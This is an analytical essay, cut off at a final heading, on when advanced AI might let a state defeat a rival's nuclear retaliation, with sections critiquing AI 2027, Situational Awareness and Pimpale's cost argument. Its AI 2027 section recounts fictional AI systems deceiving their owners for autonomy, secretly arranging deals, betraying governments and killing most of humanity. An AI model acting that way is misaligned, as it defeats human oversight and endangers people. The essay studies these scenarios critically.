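# When Could Advanced AI Undermine Nuclear Second-Strike Forces? Scenario Dates and Defense Assessments

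## What makes a nuclear force able to retaliate, and how it could lose that ability

Nuclear-armed states deter one another mainly by being able to retaliate. Even for a much stronger state, it makes little sense to attack a country that could still devastate it afterward. Advanced AI might take away a country's ability to retaliate, for instance by finding the submarines and missile trucks that now survive by hiding. People who have studied the question disagree by a decade or more about when this could happen.

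Some forecasters who expect superhuman AI in the late 2020s think nuclear forces would lose the ability to retaliate soon afterwards. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests a later date, the mid-2030s, when he thinks AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report that participants in the RAND Corporation's 2017 workshops agreed that AI had significant potential to undermine deterrence by 2040. But the analyst Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who discussed the subject on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

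These dates refer to different things, so they are not competing estimates. Pimpale's is the date when certain weapons become affordable. The RAND participants were considering the stability of deterrence, which could fail even while every submarine was still safe. Stefanick's judgment covers only one kind of weapon.

### The terms

A *second-strike capability* is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Cold War strategists used a more concrete term, "assured destruction," which the University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* defines as having secure forces large enough to destroy much of an adversary's industry and population even after suffering a first strike. How much damage is "unacceptable" is a political judgment, and analysts disagree about how many surviving warheads would be enough.

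*Counterforce* means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. According to Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, American war plans include counterforce strikes meant to limit damage by reducing the number of enemy warheads that arrive, though planners accept that some would. A *splendid first strike* is a counterforce attack so complete that no meaningful retaliation follows. A state that could carry one out against its main rivals would have *nuclear primacy*. Success depends on whether the opponent can still retaliate meaningfully, not on how many missiles are destroyed, which is why Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, requires the attacker to destroy "almost all" of the launchers, so that whatever remains no longer deters.

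### How each kind of weapon survives

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Lieber and Press, 2017) names three ways to protect a nuclear force: hardening it, concealing it, and having enough weapons in enough different forms that some will survive an attack.

Missiles in silos rely on hardening. A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground. Rivals know exactly where it is, but they need a nearly direct hit to destroy the missile inside. For most of the Cold War, long-range missiles were not accurate enough to do this. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. This increase came from better guidance and navigation, well before superhuman AI was available. Planners generally assign two warheads to each silo, according to Acton and Panda. If each has a 90% chance of destroying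 the silo and the two fail independently, one silo in a hundred survives.

Silos still have the advantage of reacting faster than any other launcher, and their communications are the hardest to disrupt, as Pimpale points out. A government that detects an attack can therefore fire its silo-based missiles before the incoming warheads land, which is called *launch on warning*. It has little time to do so, because a land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China.

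A *road-mobile launcher* is a truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile. Russia and China have them and the United States does not. The truck is easy to destroy once an attacker knows where it is, so its crew hides it under netting or bridges or in tunnels and moves it in short bursts, preferably at night or under cloud. Even after being spotted, the truck may survive by driving on while the attacking weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model in which an attacker whose weapons take ten minutes to arrive would need three 475-kiloton warheads to cover the area that one launcher could have reached. With accurate cruise missiles fired from close by, the attacker would need only one or two warheads, but seeing the missiles gather near its borders would probably alarm the defender.

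*Ballistic-missile submarines* also survive by hiding, because most sensors work poorly in seawater. Radar barely penetrates it, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far, becoming distorted on the way. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that improved propellers, hull coatings and machinery have made submarines so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. He said a single boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, so he thinks one escaped submarine is probably enough to deny an attacker any meaningful victory.

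Bombers are more vulnerable. On the runway they are soft targets at known locations, and they survive by dispersing to other airfields or taking off before the warheads arrive. Once airborne, they can wait for orders or turn back, unlike missiles, but to retaliate they must still get through air defenses. Pimpale leaves them off his list of what a disarming strike must destroy.

All of these weapons also depend on nuclear command, control and communications (*NC3*), the people, sensors and links that detect an attack and carry launch orders. American NC3 has more than 150 component systems, including infrared satellites that detect the heat of a launch, ground radars, and command posts on land and in the air. A submarine that survives an attack may be useless if it never receives an order, but governments have planned for this. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister,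 for the commander to open if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country.

### Four ways AI might defeat retaliation

The proposals fall under four headings.

**Finding submarines.** Machine learning could help find submarines by combining sonar readings, small disturbances in the magnetic field around a steel hull, and surface wakes that satellite radar might pick up. Each of these signals is faint and means little on its own. Underwater drones could follow a submarine once other systems had located it.

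To find mobile launchers, AI would sort through satellite images and intercepted signals. The United States probably already collects more of this material than its analysts can read. Narrowing the area where a launcher might be reduces the number of warheads an attacker must use on it, so AI could be useful without giving an exact position at every moment. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats the search for missiles and for submarines as one intelligence problem and argues that success would make preventive strikes more feasible. But the physical problems are quite different, and progress in finding launchers on land need not help find submarines.

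Software can help a country intercept the warheads that survive its first strike by predicting their trajectories and telling real warheads from decoys. Pimpale puts more weight on price. Missile defense has been uneconomical because an interceptor costs more than the missile it stops, but he expects AI to make interceptors much cheaper for whichever country leads in developing it.

**Disabling NC3.** A cyber operation might blind early-warning systems or stop a launch order from getting through. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues generally that AI in an adversary's hands could pose new threats to command and control. Rehman's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (2025) allows that superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) might yield a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defenses and disable enemy command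 systems.

An attacker would probably need several of these routes at once, because tracking every submarine does not disarm a country that also has missiles on trucks and in silos. Some routes make others easier. Acton and Panda describe missile defense as a way to intercept missiles that survive a counterforce strike, and Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack could delay the response while the attacker hunts for launchers. In principle, perfect interception or a complete and lasting shutdown of NC3 could prevent retaliation alone, but a state facing perfect missile defense could still send a nuclear weapon by sea or smuggle one in, and a shutdown of NC3 would have to overcome arrangements like Britain's letters of last resort.

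A particular country can therefore be disarmed once the slowest of the routes its attacker needs becomes available. A forecast of when submarines will be trackable is not enough on its own to predict when a country will lose its ability to retaliate.

### Having the means, trusting them, and fearing them

Forecasts about AI and nuclear weapons also tend to treat three events as one, though they can happen years apart: the attacker gains the means for a splendid first strike, the attacker comes to trust those means enough to use them, and the defender comes to fear that the attacker has them or soon will.

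*Means*, the most physical of these, requires that the sensors, weapons and software exist in the field in sufficient numbers and work against the force as it stands on the day of the attack. A design, a laboratory result or a fall in costs is not enough. Even if Pimpale is right about costs in the mid-2030s, the attacker would still have to build and deploy the systems.

*Trust* is harder to date because nobody can rehearse the attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy on the 80,000 Hours podcast, asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Cyber operations have the same difficulty. Testing malware on the real command network could look like the start of a war, so the attacker has to practice on a model of that network, and the model is only as accurate as the attacker's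 knowledge of a very secret system. This suggests that trust would come well after means, if at all, but it could also come too early. Geist and Lohn worry that people who have watched AI do well at everyday decisions will trust it more in nuclear matters than is warranted. A leader who wrongly trusted a disarming system could start a nuclear war while a splendid first strike was still impossible.

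*Fear* requires the least technology, because a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing," as Geist and Lohn write. They think a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. A defender that expects to lose its deterrent soon has a reason to act while it still has one. It might build more weapons or rely more on launch on warning. In a crisis, it might fire first because it expects to lose its missiles otherwise, a danger that the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) also raises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that nuclear powers on hair-trigger alert would have to take more ambiguous warning signs seriously. A rival could also use this fear for political gain, since a state that believes it is vulnerable may make concessions without being attacked.

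By this measure, the date may already have passed. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that Russia and China both appeared to believe the United States was trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. Their claim is an interpretation of what Russian and Chinese officials and analysts think, and either country could have formed this belief even if the United States had no working system.

A defender might also fail to notice a new threat to its forces in time. Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not detect improvements in how the United States processes intelligence it already gathers, whereas they would notice millions of new sensors in the ocean. Panda, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, makes a related point about AI breakthroughs in general, citing the response to the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. American aircraft picked up the radioactive traces, but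 analysts still argued over whether they came from a weapon, and for well over a year President Truman seems to have doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A defender that missed an attacker's advance would have taken no new precautions, which is the most favorable case for a disarming strike.

### Why destroying most of the force is not enough

An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to destroy all of a country's hidden launch platforms. Suppose the country has 53 of them, counting both trucks and submarines, and the attacker has the same chance *p* of destroying each. Suppose also that the outcomes are independent, so missing one platform doesn't make the attacker more likely to miss another. The chance of destroying all 53 is then *p*⁵³.

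| Chance of destroying each platform | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | about 0.4% |
| 99% | 0.53 | about 59% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | about 95% |

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each platform would do enormous damage to the force but have almost no chance of destroying all of it. Even odds of destroying every platform require a success rate of about 98.7% against each one, and a 90% chance requires 99.8%. Success against a platform means finding it, tracking it, getting a weapon there in time, and having the weapon work. If each of those four steps succeeds 97.4% of the time, the attacker destroys the platform only 90% of the time.

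The table treats all platforms alike, but real ones differ. A good missile defense might intercept the missiles from the five survivors in the top row if they are trucks with one missile each, but probably not if one of them is a submarine with 200 warheads.

The independence assumption matters even more. Real failures would often have a common cause, such as a type of decoy that the software accepts as genuine, a wrong belief about where submarines patrol, or a data link that the defender manages to jam. If the system in the 90% case works against either every platform or none, the chance of a clean sweep rises from 0.4% to 90%. In the remaining 10% of cases, the defender's entire hidden force survives and can fire back.

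For an attacker with a 99.9% chance of destroying each platform, a flaw shared across its attacks is a greater risk than individual misses. If there is a 10% chance that such a flaw would spare at least some of the force, the chance of destroying everything falls from 95% to about 85%, and better tracking of individual platforms cannot raise it above 90%. The attacker would also have to guess how likely such a flaw is, because exercises against a few trucks or submarines at a time might never expose one that appears only when the defender uses all its countermeasures at once.

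## The late-2020s view: AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

The earliest dates come from forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research within a few years, improve very quickly, and then start designing weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scenario month by month, as a race between the United States and China. Both discuss nuclear forces only briefly, and neither gives a date on which retaliation becomes impossible. Any such date has to be inferred from the dates they give for superintelligence or new weapons.

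### The scenario up to October 2027

AI 2027 presents its story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival, as a forecast. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the only experts it singles out are specialists in AI governance and technical AI work. It warns that everything after 2026 is much less certain than earlier events, because from then on AI is speeding up its own development.

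In the AI 2027 scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It does the work of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and more cheaply. AI that meets the same standard across all AI research tasks follows in August, AI vastly better than the best human researcher in November, and superintelligence in December.

In AI 2027, American defense officials begin to take seriously the possibility that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence in August 2027. They also ask whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" to cyberattack. Diplomats wonder whether the United States and China could avoid nuclear war if deterrence were failing. By then, AI is speeding up research 25-fold at OpenBrain and tenfold in China, but neither country yet has a new weapon that threatens the other's nuclear forces.

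The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using a model that may be working against them.

### The race ending

In the first ending, the committee keeps the model running, and the model builds a successor, Agent-5, that secretly serves it. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that Agent-5 moves slowly even after it becomes superintelligent, because people still have physical advantages, including nuclear weapons, and might be able to stop it permanently if it acted rashly.

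By mid-2028 Agent-5 has convinced American commanders that China is using AI to build new drones, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare an "AI-assisted nuclear first strike." Agent-5 has been deceiving its owners for months to gain more autonomy, and the Chinese AI systems are making the same argument in Beijing, so its warning is not good evidence that AI 2027 considers such a strike possible. Nothing else in the ending confirms that either country could carry one out.

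Agent-5 also promises weapons that can resist whatever China can produce "within a few months." The phrase could mean that the American weapons will be ready in a few months, or that they will withstand anything China builds in that time. Either way, resisting Chinese weapons is a different and easier task than destroying China's ability to retaliate.

AI 2027 raises the idea of a disarming strike in a footnote that lists possible weapons. Undersea drones would find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, then attack them all at once to prevent retaliation. The footnote puts the number of drones needed at "perhaps a few thousand", depending on how far away each one can detect a submarine. It also lists intelligence analysis. Close to a million people now process the data that the United States collects on its enemies, and Agent-5 could study each piece more carefully at much lower cost. This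 could help an attacker find mobile missile launchers, but the footnote does not mention launchers or silos.

In AI 2027, American and Chinese factories are producing a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. Three thousand undersea drones would be 0.3% of that monthly number, so manufacturing would hardly limit the drone fleet. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War, which it calls a reasonable guess but a very uncertain one.

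In 2029 both countries have new interceptors for intercontinental missiles and new missiles that are harder to intercept. The two governments then agree to end the buildup and replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one. The AI systems have secretly arranged this deal for their own benefit. Neither country attempts a first strike, and the story gives little reason to think one would have worked, since both countries have improved their missiles as well as their defenses.

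Drones do defeat submarines in this ending, but only in mid-2030, when the jointly designed AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons and then hunts the survivors, including submarine crews. This is weak evidence that a disarming strike is feasible, because an AI with no rival and nobody left to protect can take its time finding the boats. A government planning a splendid first strike would have to destroy them before any could fire. AI 2027 does not explain why no crew retaliates in the meantime.

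### The slowdown ending

In the second ending, the committee shuts down the suspect model and rebuilds its AI more carefully. OpenBrain loses its lead for a while, and by December 2027 China is considering war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown.

In AI 2027, nuclear deterrence is still working in February 2028. OpenBrain's new model, Safer-3, lays out the president's options, one of which is to race ahead until the United States can crush China militarily. Safer-3 warns that China might anticipate this and start a war to prevent it, possibly a nuclear one, and that China is already making vague threats. The president chooses to race anyway. He hopes China won't fight, and thinks that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

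In AI 2027's slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. But the robot buildup is faster, with output projected to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year. In May the robot army is still much smaller than human armies. A deal stops the contest in July, three months after superintelligence arrives, and as in the race ending, nobody attempts a first strike.

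In this ending, the United States prevails without a disarming strike. China's AI betrays its government and, around 2030, helps a protest movement carry out a bloodless coup. In the race ending, too, AI gains control mainly by deceiving governments that still have their nuclear weapons. Readers who cite *AI 2027* as a forecast of disarming strikes are therefore relying more on its footnote than on its plot. *AI 2027* seems to suggest that sufficiently capable AI could get around a nuclear deterrent by political means, leaving the submarines untouched.

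The story covers Russia in even less detail. Russia lags far behind in AI and hints at "strategic countermeasures," but neither ending describes what happens to its arsenal. A state seeking nuclear primacy would have to deal with Russia's forces as well as China's.

### Aschenbrenner's stronger claim

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes the more direct claim that a country with superintelligence could probably destroy an opponent's nuclear deterrent before the opponent used it. According to a summary in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, AI would use sensors to find the weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them. The sensors would have to find quiet submarines and mobile launchers, while the drones would slip into enemy territory and sabotage the forces there. Aschenbrenner also describes much better missile defense, with robot factories mass-producing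 interceptors, and superhuman hacking that could shut down a rival's military.

Together, these proposals cover all four routes to defeating retaliation. The infiltrating drones could also reach silos, which the footnote in *AI 2027* leaves out. A drone that disabled a missile in its silo would not need a nuclear warhead, and the defender's launch-detection satellites might give no warning. But the drone would have to reach the silo unnoticed and get through or around a structure built to survive a nearby nuclear explosion. Other drones would have to do the same at every other silo before the defender understood what was happening.

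Aschenbrenner expects a lead of "a couple years" in superintelligence to bring complete military dominance. He thinks a lead of months could also be decisive if AI improved so fast that the leader had superhuman systems while its rival had roughly human-level ones. But a few months would leave little time to build sensor networks or drone fleets, so in that case he puts more weight on hacking and on smaller numbers of drones.

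The case that the shorter lead would be enough is therefore weaker for nuclear forces than for conventional ones. A cyberattack that crippled an army's logistics would be a great victory in a conventional war, but to prevent nuclear retaliation it would also have to defeat arrangements like Britain's letters of last resort.

The Free Press quotes Aschenbrenner as predicting that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and be smarter than his readers by the end of the decade. He gives no separate date for the disarming of a nuclear power. Assuming the leader used a full two-year lead to build its forces, the date would be about 2030 if superintelligence came in 2028, or about 2032 if it came in 2030. These dates are calculated from his premises and do not appear in his essay.

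Lawfare says that if he were right, the first country to develop such AI would soon be the only one with usable nuclear weapons, and it could demand tribute from other countries or annex them. People take the claim seriously because of these consequences, even when they think it unlikely, but the consequences don't affect whether the sensors and drones would work.

### The argument at its strongest

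The strongest argument for a late-2020s date starts from the fact that research has made protected weapons vulnerable before. According to Lieber and Press's estimates, better guidance turned American submarine warheads from poor weapons against hardened silos into good ones in 32 years. If AI made the whole process of developing weapons ten times as fast, an advance of that size would take a little over three years.

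Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine much more research labor than a tenfold speedup would require. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Multiplying the two gives the working time of about 15 million researchers. By mid-2028 copies of Agent-5 think 200 times as fast as people, so each does a century of thinking in half a year. In the other ending, Safer-3 predicts that it will advance civilization by decades in a year or two if the government uses it aggressively in the economy and the military.

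So much expert labor would also make it easier to pursue several approaches at once. A defense ministry now has to divide its best engineers between submarine detection, launcher tracking and missile defense. With AI researchers, it could fully staff all three and try hundreds of designs for each. The defender would still depend mostly on submarines and missile trucks built years earlier. An attacker might not need near-perfect technology if its sensors were decades newer than the submarines.

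The best reason to take Aschenbrenner's shorter lead seriously is that a small lead in time can become a large lead in knowledge. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is making a year of progress in AI algorithms every week by September 2027, when DeepCent is two months behind. If weapons research moved at the same rate, a two-month lead would equal between eight and nine years of progress.

However, weapons research probably wouldn't move at that rate, and AI 2027's own account of AI research suggests why. OpenBrain's enormous workforce speeds up algorithmic progress by only about 50 times because it runs short of computing power for experiments. Experiments on a submarine detector would require ships, instruments and a real ocean. AI 2027 acknowledges that its robot designers still need real-world experience, though less than human experts would, and describes the bottleneck in robot production as physical.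 The most important disagreement between people who accept the late-2020s dates and people who don't is probably over how much AI could shorten this physical work.

The length of the lead matters just as much. In the race ending, DeepCent is about three months behind in November 2027, and new weapons take a year or two to appear after superintelligence. China can begin its own buildup long before the American one is complete, and by 2029 both countries have new interceptors and missiles. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would let the United States finish a one-year buildup before China had started. Anyone who expects a close race and also expects superintelligence to disarm the loser needs to explain how the leader would field its weapons within a few months.

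### What the two texts leave out

Neither AI 2027 nor Situational Awareness gives a range at which a sensor could detect a submarine, so the guess of a few thousand drones has no stated basis. Neither text addresses false alarms, which matter a great deal because an attacker must strike every real submarine at the same moment and cannot waste drones on whales or shipwrecks.

AI 2027 describes no test program either. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-5 proves itself the best American strategist in every wargame and simulation. But if a simulated submarine hunt misrepresents the ocean or the enemy's habits, every drone may make the same mistake. An attacker could look for such a shared flaw by trailing real submarines for months, but the defender might notice and change how its submarines operate.

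The attacker would also need a way to deal with land-based missiles, and the footnote doesn't cover how that would be coordinated with the undersea drones.

A defender of the late-2020s view could fairly reply that this asks too much. AI 2027 describes the footnote's list as very incomplete and compares forecasting the strategy of superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. An engineer in 1900 could not have specified a guided missile, but guided missiles were later built. This is a good reason not to rule out a surprising method, but it gives little support for 2028 over 2038, because we don't know when an unknown invention would arrive.

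The *AI 2027* team's apparent forecasting successes concern AI software and the politics around it. In August 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario that correctly anticipated large training runs and American controls on chip exports. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, credits it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026, though he is judging his own team's work. The weapons in *AI 2027* do not appear until 2028, so events have not yet tested that part of the forecast.

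### How the authors have moved their dates

The *AI 2027* authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, but their medians were somewhat later, according to their November 2025 note on the scenario's web version. Such forecasts have a long tail, so one year can be more likely than any other even when more than half of the probability falls after it. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder when the scenario came out.

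In July 2025, AI 2027 updated its forecasting model, which made its median date for the superhuman coder a year and a half later, but it still treated 2027 as a serious possibility. In December 2025, it replaced a graph of AI's progress on coding tasks because the original curve had been drawn incorrectly.

Their next large scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this a recommendation and explicitly denies that it is a prediction, and Kokotajlo repeated the point in an interview with 80,000 Hours later that month (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The title therefore doesn't mean that the team now expects superintelligence 13 years later than before. Without the governments' intervention, superintelligence in the new scenario would have arrived in 2030, two to three years later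 than in the old one.

The AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario does not mention nuclear forces or give a new date for the weapons that the earlier story placed in 2028 and 2029. A rough substitute is to keep the original intervals and move the starting point. If Agent-5's weapons arrive a few months after mid-2028, and the interceptors by the end of 2029 at the latest, they appear about 20 to 33 months after the superhuman coder and about 11 to 24 months after superintelligence. The later dates in the last column below are calculated from these intervals, and none of the authors has endorsed them.

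| Starting point | Milestone | New weapons appear |
|---|---|---|
| The 2027 scenario as written | Superhuman coder, March 2027 | Late 2028 to end of 2029 |
| The same date moved back by the July 2025 revision | Superhuman coder, September 2028 | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 |
| Lifland's median at publication | Superhuman coder, 2030 | Late 2031 to late 2033 |
| The 2026 scenario without government intervention | Superintelligence, 2030 | End of 2030 to end of 2032 |

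The authors' later dates move the "late-2020s view" to the early 2030s. The earliest row remains possible, since they did not rule out 2027 when they revised the median. But the table shows when new weapons would appear, and an attacker would need more time to build enough of them, test them and learn to trust them. The fixed intervals are also an assumption. They might be shorter with a later start, because factories would have more robots by then, or longer because of ordinary delays in testing and production.

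The range widens further because AI 2027 says AI could go from roughly the level of a research engineer to surpassing people at everything up to five times faster or slower than in its scenario. In the original scenario, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, so the slow case would take 45 months. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2030, superintelligence would follow in December 2033 and the new weapons between late 2034 and the end of 2035. Pimpale expects AI to have made military hardware ten times cheaper by about then.

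## The 2030s view: counterforce becomes affordable through cheap mass production

Pimpale reaches his mid-2030s date without assuming superintelligence or factories full of robots. His longer essay is set between 2032 and 2038, when AI can do most programming and almost all routine office work. He thinks a country well ahead in this AI could cut its hardware costs tenfold and so afford a disarming strike. Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and used to evaluate AI systems, so his background is in AI, not weapons production.

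His assumptions about AI are fairly modest. He notes that AI in 2026 can complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person about an hour, and he expects it to handle tasks that take several days by the early 2030s. If the length of these tasks doubled only once a year, it would reach 32 hours by 2031. His claim that capable software will lead to cheap hardware is harder to support.

### What the attacker would have to buy

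Pimpale lists six things that an attacker must manage at the same time:

| Requirement | Why it has been hard | What he thinks would change |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Satellites and radars detect an attack before it lands | Little, because missiles fired from submarines near the coast already leave very little warning |
| Destroy submarines at sea | Nobody can search whole oceans continuously | Large fleets of satellites and underwater drones become affordable |
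| Destroy mobile launchers | They move and hide once they leave their garrisons | Radar satellites watch the roads continuously |
| Destroy silos | Each one needs a nearly direct hit | Guidance improves further |
| Intercept surviving missiles | Interceptors cost more than missiles | Interceptors become much cheaper |
| Overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons | A strike would kill millions of civilians | More accurate missiles can carry much smaller warheads |

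Pimpale argues that all six requirements have been prohibitively expensive and that none is physically impossible. The cost argument fits some of them better than others. Reluctance to kill millions of people isn't a matter of cost, and he thinks the United States could already build satellites to track trucks if it wanted to. He also considers launch on warning the requirement that depends least on AI. His date therefore rests mainly on submarines and missile defense, which both need very large numbers of new machines.

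The longer essay is also less confident than the article about submarines. It acknowledges that several ways of detecting them have hard physical limits. Buying more sensors may not fill the gaps that all of the sensors share.

Pimpale thinks a surprise attack is most feasible in peacetime, when most missile trucks are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. He also says the plan depends on missile defense, since some weapons will always survive. But he admits that nobody could hide a missile defense on the scale he has in mind. A defender that saw it being built over several years would have good reason to disperse its trucks and send more submarines to sea, and the attacker would lose the advantage of surprise.

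### Where the tenfold saving would come from

Pimpale argues that hardware could become cheaper because aerospace companies spend much of their money on desk work. He looks at the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending and administration, including legal and finance staff, makes up another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes to building and launching the rockets.

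If AI made all research and administration free, these companies would still have to pay for building and launching, so their total costs would fall only to between a half and a third of their current level. To reach a tenth, they would also have to cut building and launch costs by 68% to 80%. The accounts support a twofold or threefold saving fairly well, but the rest of the tenfold figure is a forecast.

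Pimpale gives reasons to expect further savings. Building a rocket takes engineers as well as welders, and the prices of purchased parts include the cost of designing them. His example is the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and testing, which the manufacturer has to recover from a small number of sales. He expects larger savings on military products than on commercial ones because military products involve more paperwork and require staff with security clearances.

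The star tracker example also shows a weakness in the argument. If a company sold 100,000 of them, design costs would hardly affect the price, even without AI. The attacker needs huge numbers of satellites and interceptors, so design would already be a small part of each one's cost. Most of the remaining cost would be materials, physical labor and factory operations, where AI without robots would help less. Pimpale himself calls mass production the biggest technical uncertainty, because much of what manufacturers know has never been written down and would be hard to teach to an AI.

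### The cost-exchange ratio

The *cost-exchange ratio* is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The defender must spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends on missiles, so the rival can always afford to add more. If an interceptor cost only $100,000, the defender would spend 10 cents per dollar, and building more missiles would become the losing strategy.

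These round numbers are illustrative, and they assume a hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors. A tenfold fall, to $1 million, would only break even, and only if every interceptor hits and every missile carries a single warhead. The example also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If AI made missiles ten times cheaper too, an interceptor would still cost ten times as much as a missile, so the argument depends on one country keeping its AI advantage to itself.

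Pimpale forecasts that the price of a real interceptor will fall from $70 million, an official American figure from 2011, to about $3 million. He thinks a company like SpaceX could make the same interceptor without AI for perhaps a quarter of the $70 million, or $17.5 million. On his figures, AI therefore accounts for a sixfold saving and better management for the rest. Each interceptor also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and he doesn't expect AI to make digging and concrete much cheaper. With the silo included, the price falls from $91 million to $24 million, which is less than fourfold, unless several interceptors share a launch site, as he suggests.

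His most striking estimate is that 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost about $20 billion, or 2.5% of what the United States spends on defense in a year. The total is a calculation, but what goes into it is mostly assumption:

| Figure | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each interceptor | 1,000 kg | Rough estimate |
| Launch price | $100 per kg | Assumes cheap reusable rockets; the current price is about $1,600 |
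| Price of each interceptor | $100,000 | A guess; a similar project's costs in 1988 suggest $0.88 million to $1.47 million in today's money |
| Total for 100,000 | $20 billion | Calculated from the other three |

With current launch prices and the 1988 costs, the same fleet would cost $248 billion to $307 billion. A superpower could still pay for it over several years, but it would be one of the largest military projects in history.

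Even the $20 billion version has a very poor cost-exchange ratio against submarines, because most of the interceptors are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. Pimpale supposes that stopping one missile might take 10,000 interceptors in orbit, and that stopping ten missiles fired from the same place would take 100,000. At $200,000 per interceptor, including launch, every extra missile on a submarine would cost the attacker another $2 billion. Missiles launched from widely separated places are easier to stop, because different interceptors are over each place.

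So the orbital defense doesn't really reverse the cost-exchange ratio. Its appeal is that a rich attacker could afford to stop the few missiles that survived its first strike, even if doing so cost far more than the missiles themselves. This might work if only a handful of missile trucks survived, but it looks much worse if a whole submarine did.

### From cheap weapons to a date

Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could build a system that finds submarines in two to four years and missile defense in three to five. He gives two to five years for everything the country needs, but since he considers missile defense essential, three years seems a better minimum than two. If the country gained its lead between 2032 and 2038, it would have its weapons between 2035 and 2043. These dates follow from his estimates, but he doesn't give them himself.

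The construction times are also judgments, and he calls his analysis qualitative. The attacker would have to launch about 90 tons a day to put 100,000 one-ton interceptors into orbit in three years.

Pimpale thinks the defender would struggle to respond because a new class of submarine would take five to seven years to enter service, even if very advanced AI did most of the design. The attacker could improve its satellites and drones several times in that period, but it would need to stay ahead throughout. He puts the current American lead in AI over China at about seven months, and expects leads to grow once governments guard AI secrets more closely and AI contributes more to its own development. That is plausible, though he is very uncertain about who would end up ahead.

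### A century of research in ten years

A country's older weapons could also become vulnerable if AI made military research much faster, whatever happened to its cost. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. After ten years at that pace, sensors would be as good as we might otherwise have expected in 2130.

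Submarines stay in service for decades, so in this scenario a navy would be left with submarines that weren't designed to evade the sensors they faced. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years ahead of what its designers should have expected at the end of its service life.

This is a thought experiment. Pruet and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, explicitly avoid predicting timelines and offer no evidence that research will become ten times faster. They say the example isn't purely speculative, because researchers already use AI to pick out faint magnetic signals and to look for materials that could make better sensors. But nobody has yet confirmed a breakthrough in those materials.

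They also show how widely opinions differ about AI and science in general. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, which would be the same tenfold speedup. But the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could slow science by helping people make good predictions from bad theories.

Even if the speedup happened, submarines might still be hard to find in 2040. A hundred years of ordinary research might not solve the problem, and the same AI might help the other side make its submarines quieter. The example is more useful as a warning about planning, because a government that orders a submarine today is betting on how good sensors will be several decades from now, and AI makes that bet much riskier.

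### Deterrents that buy time

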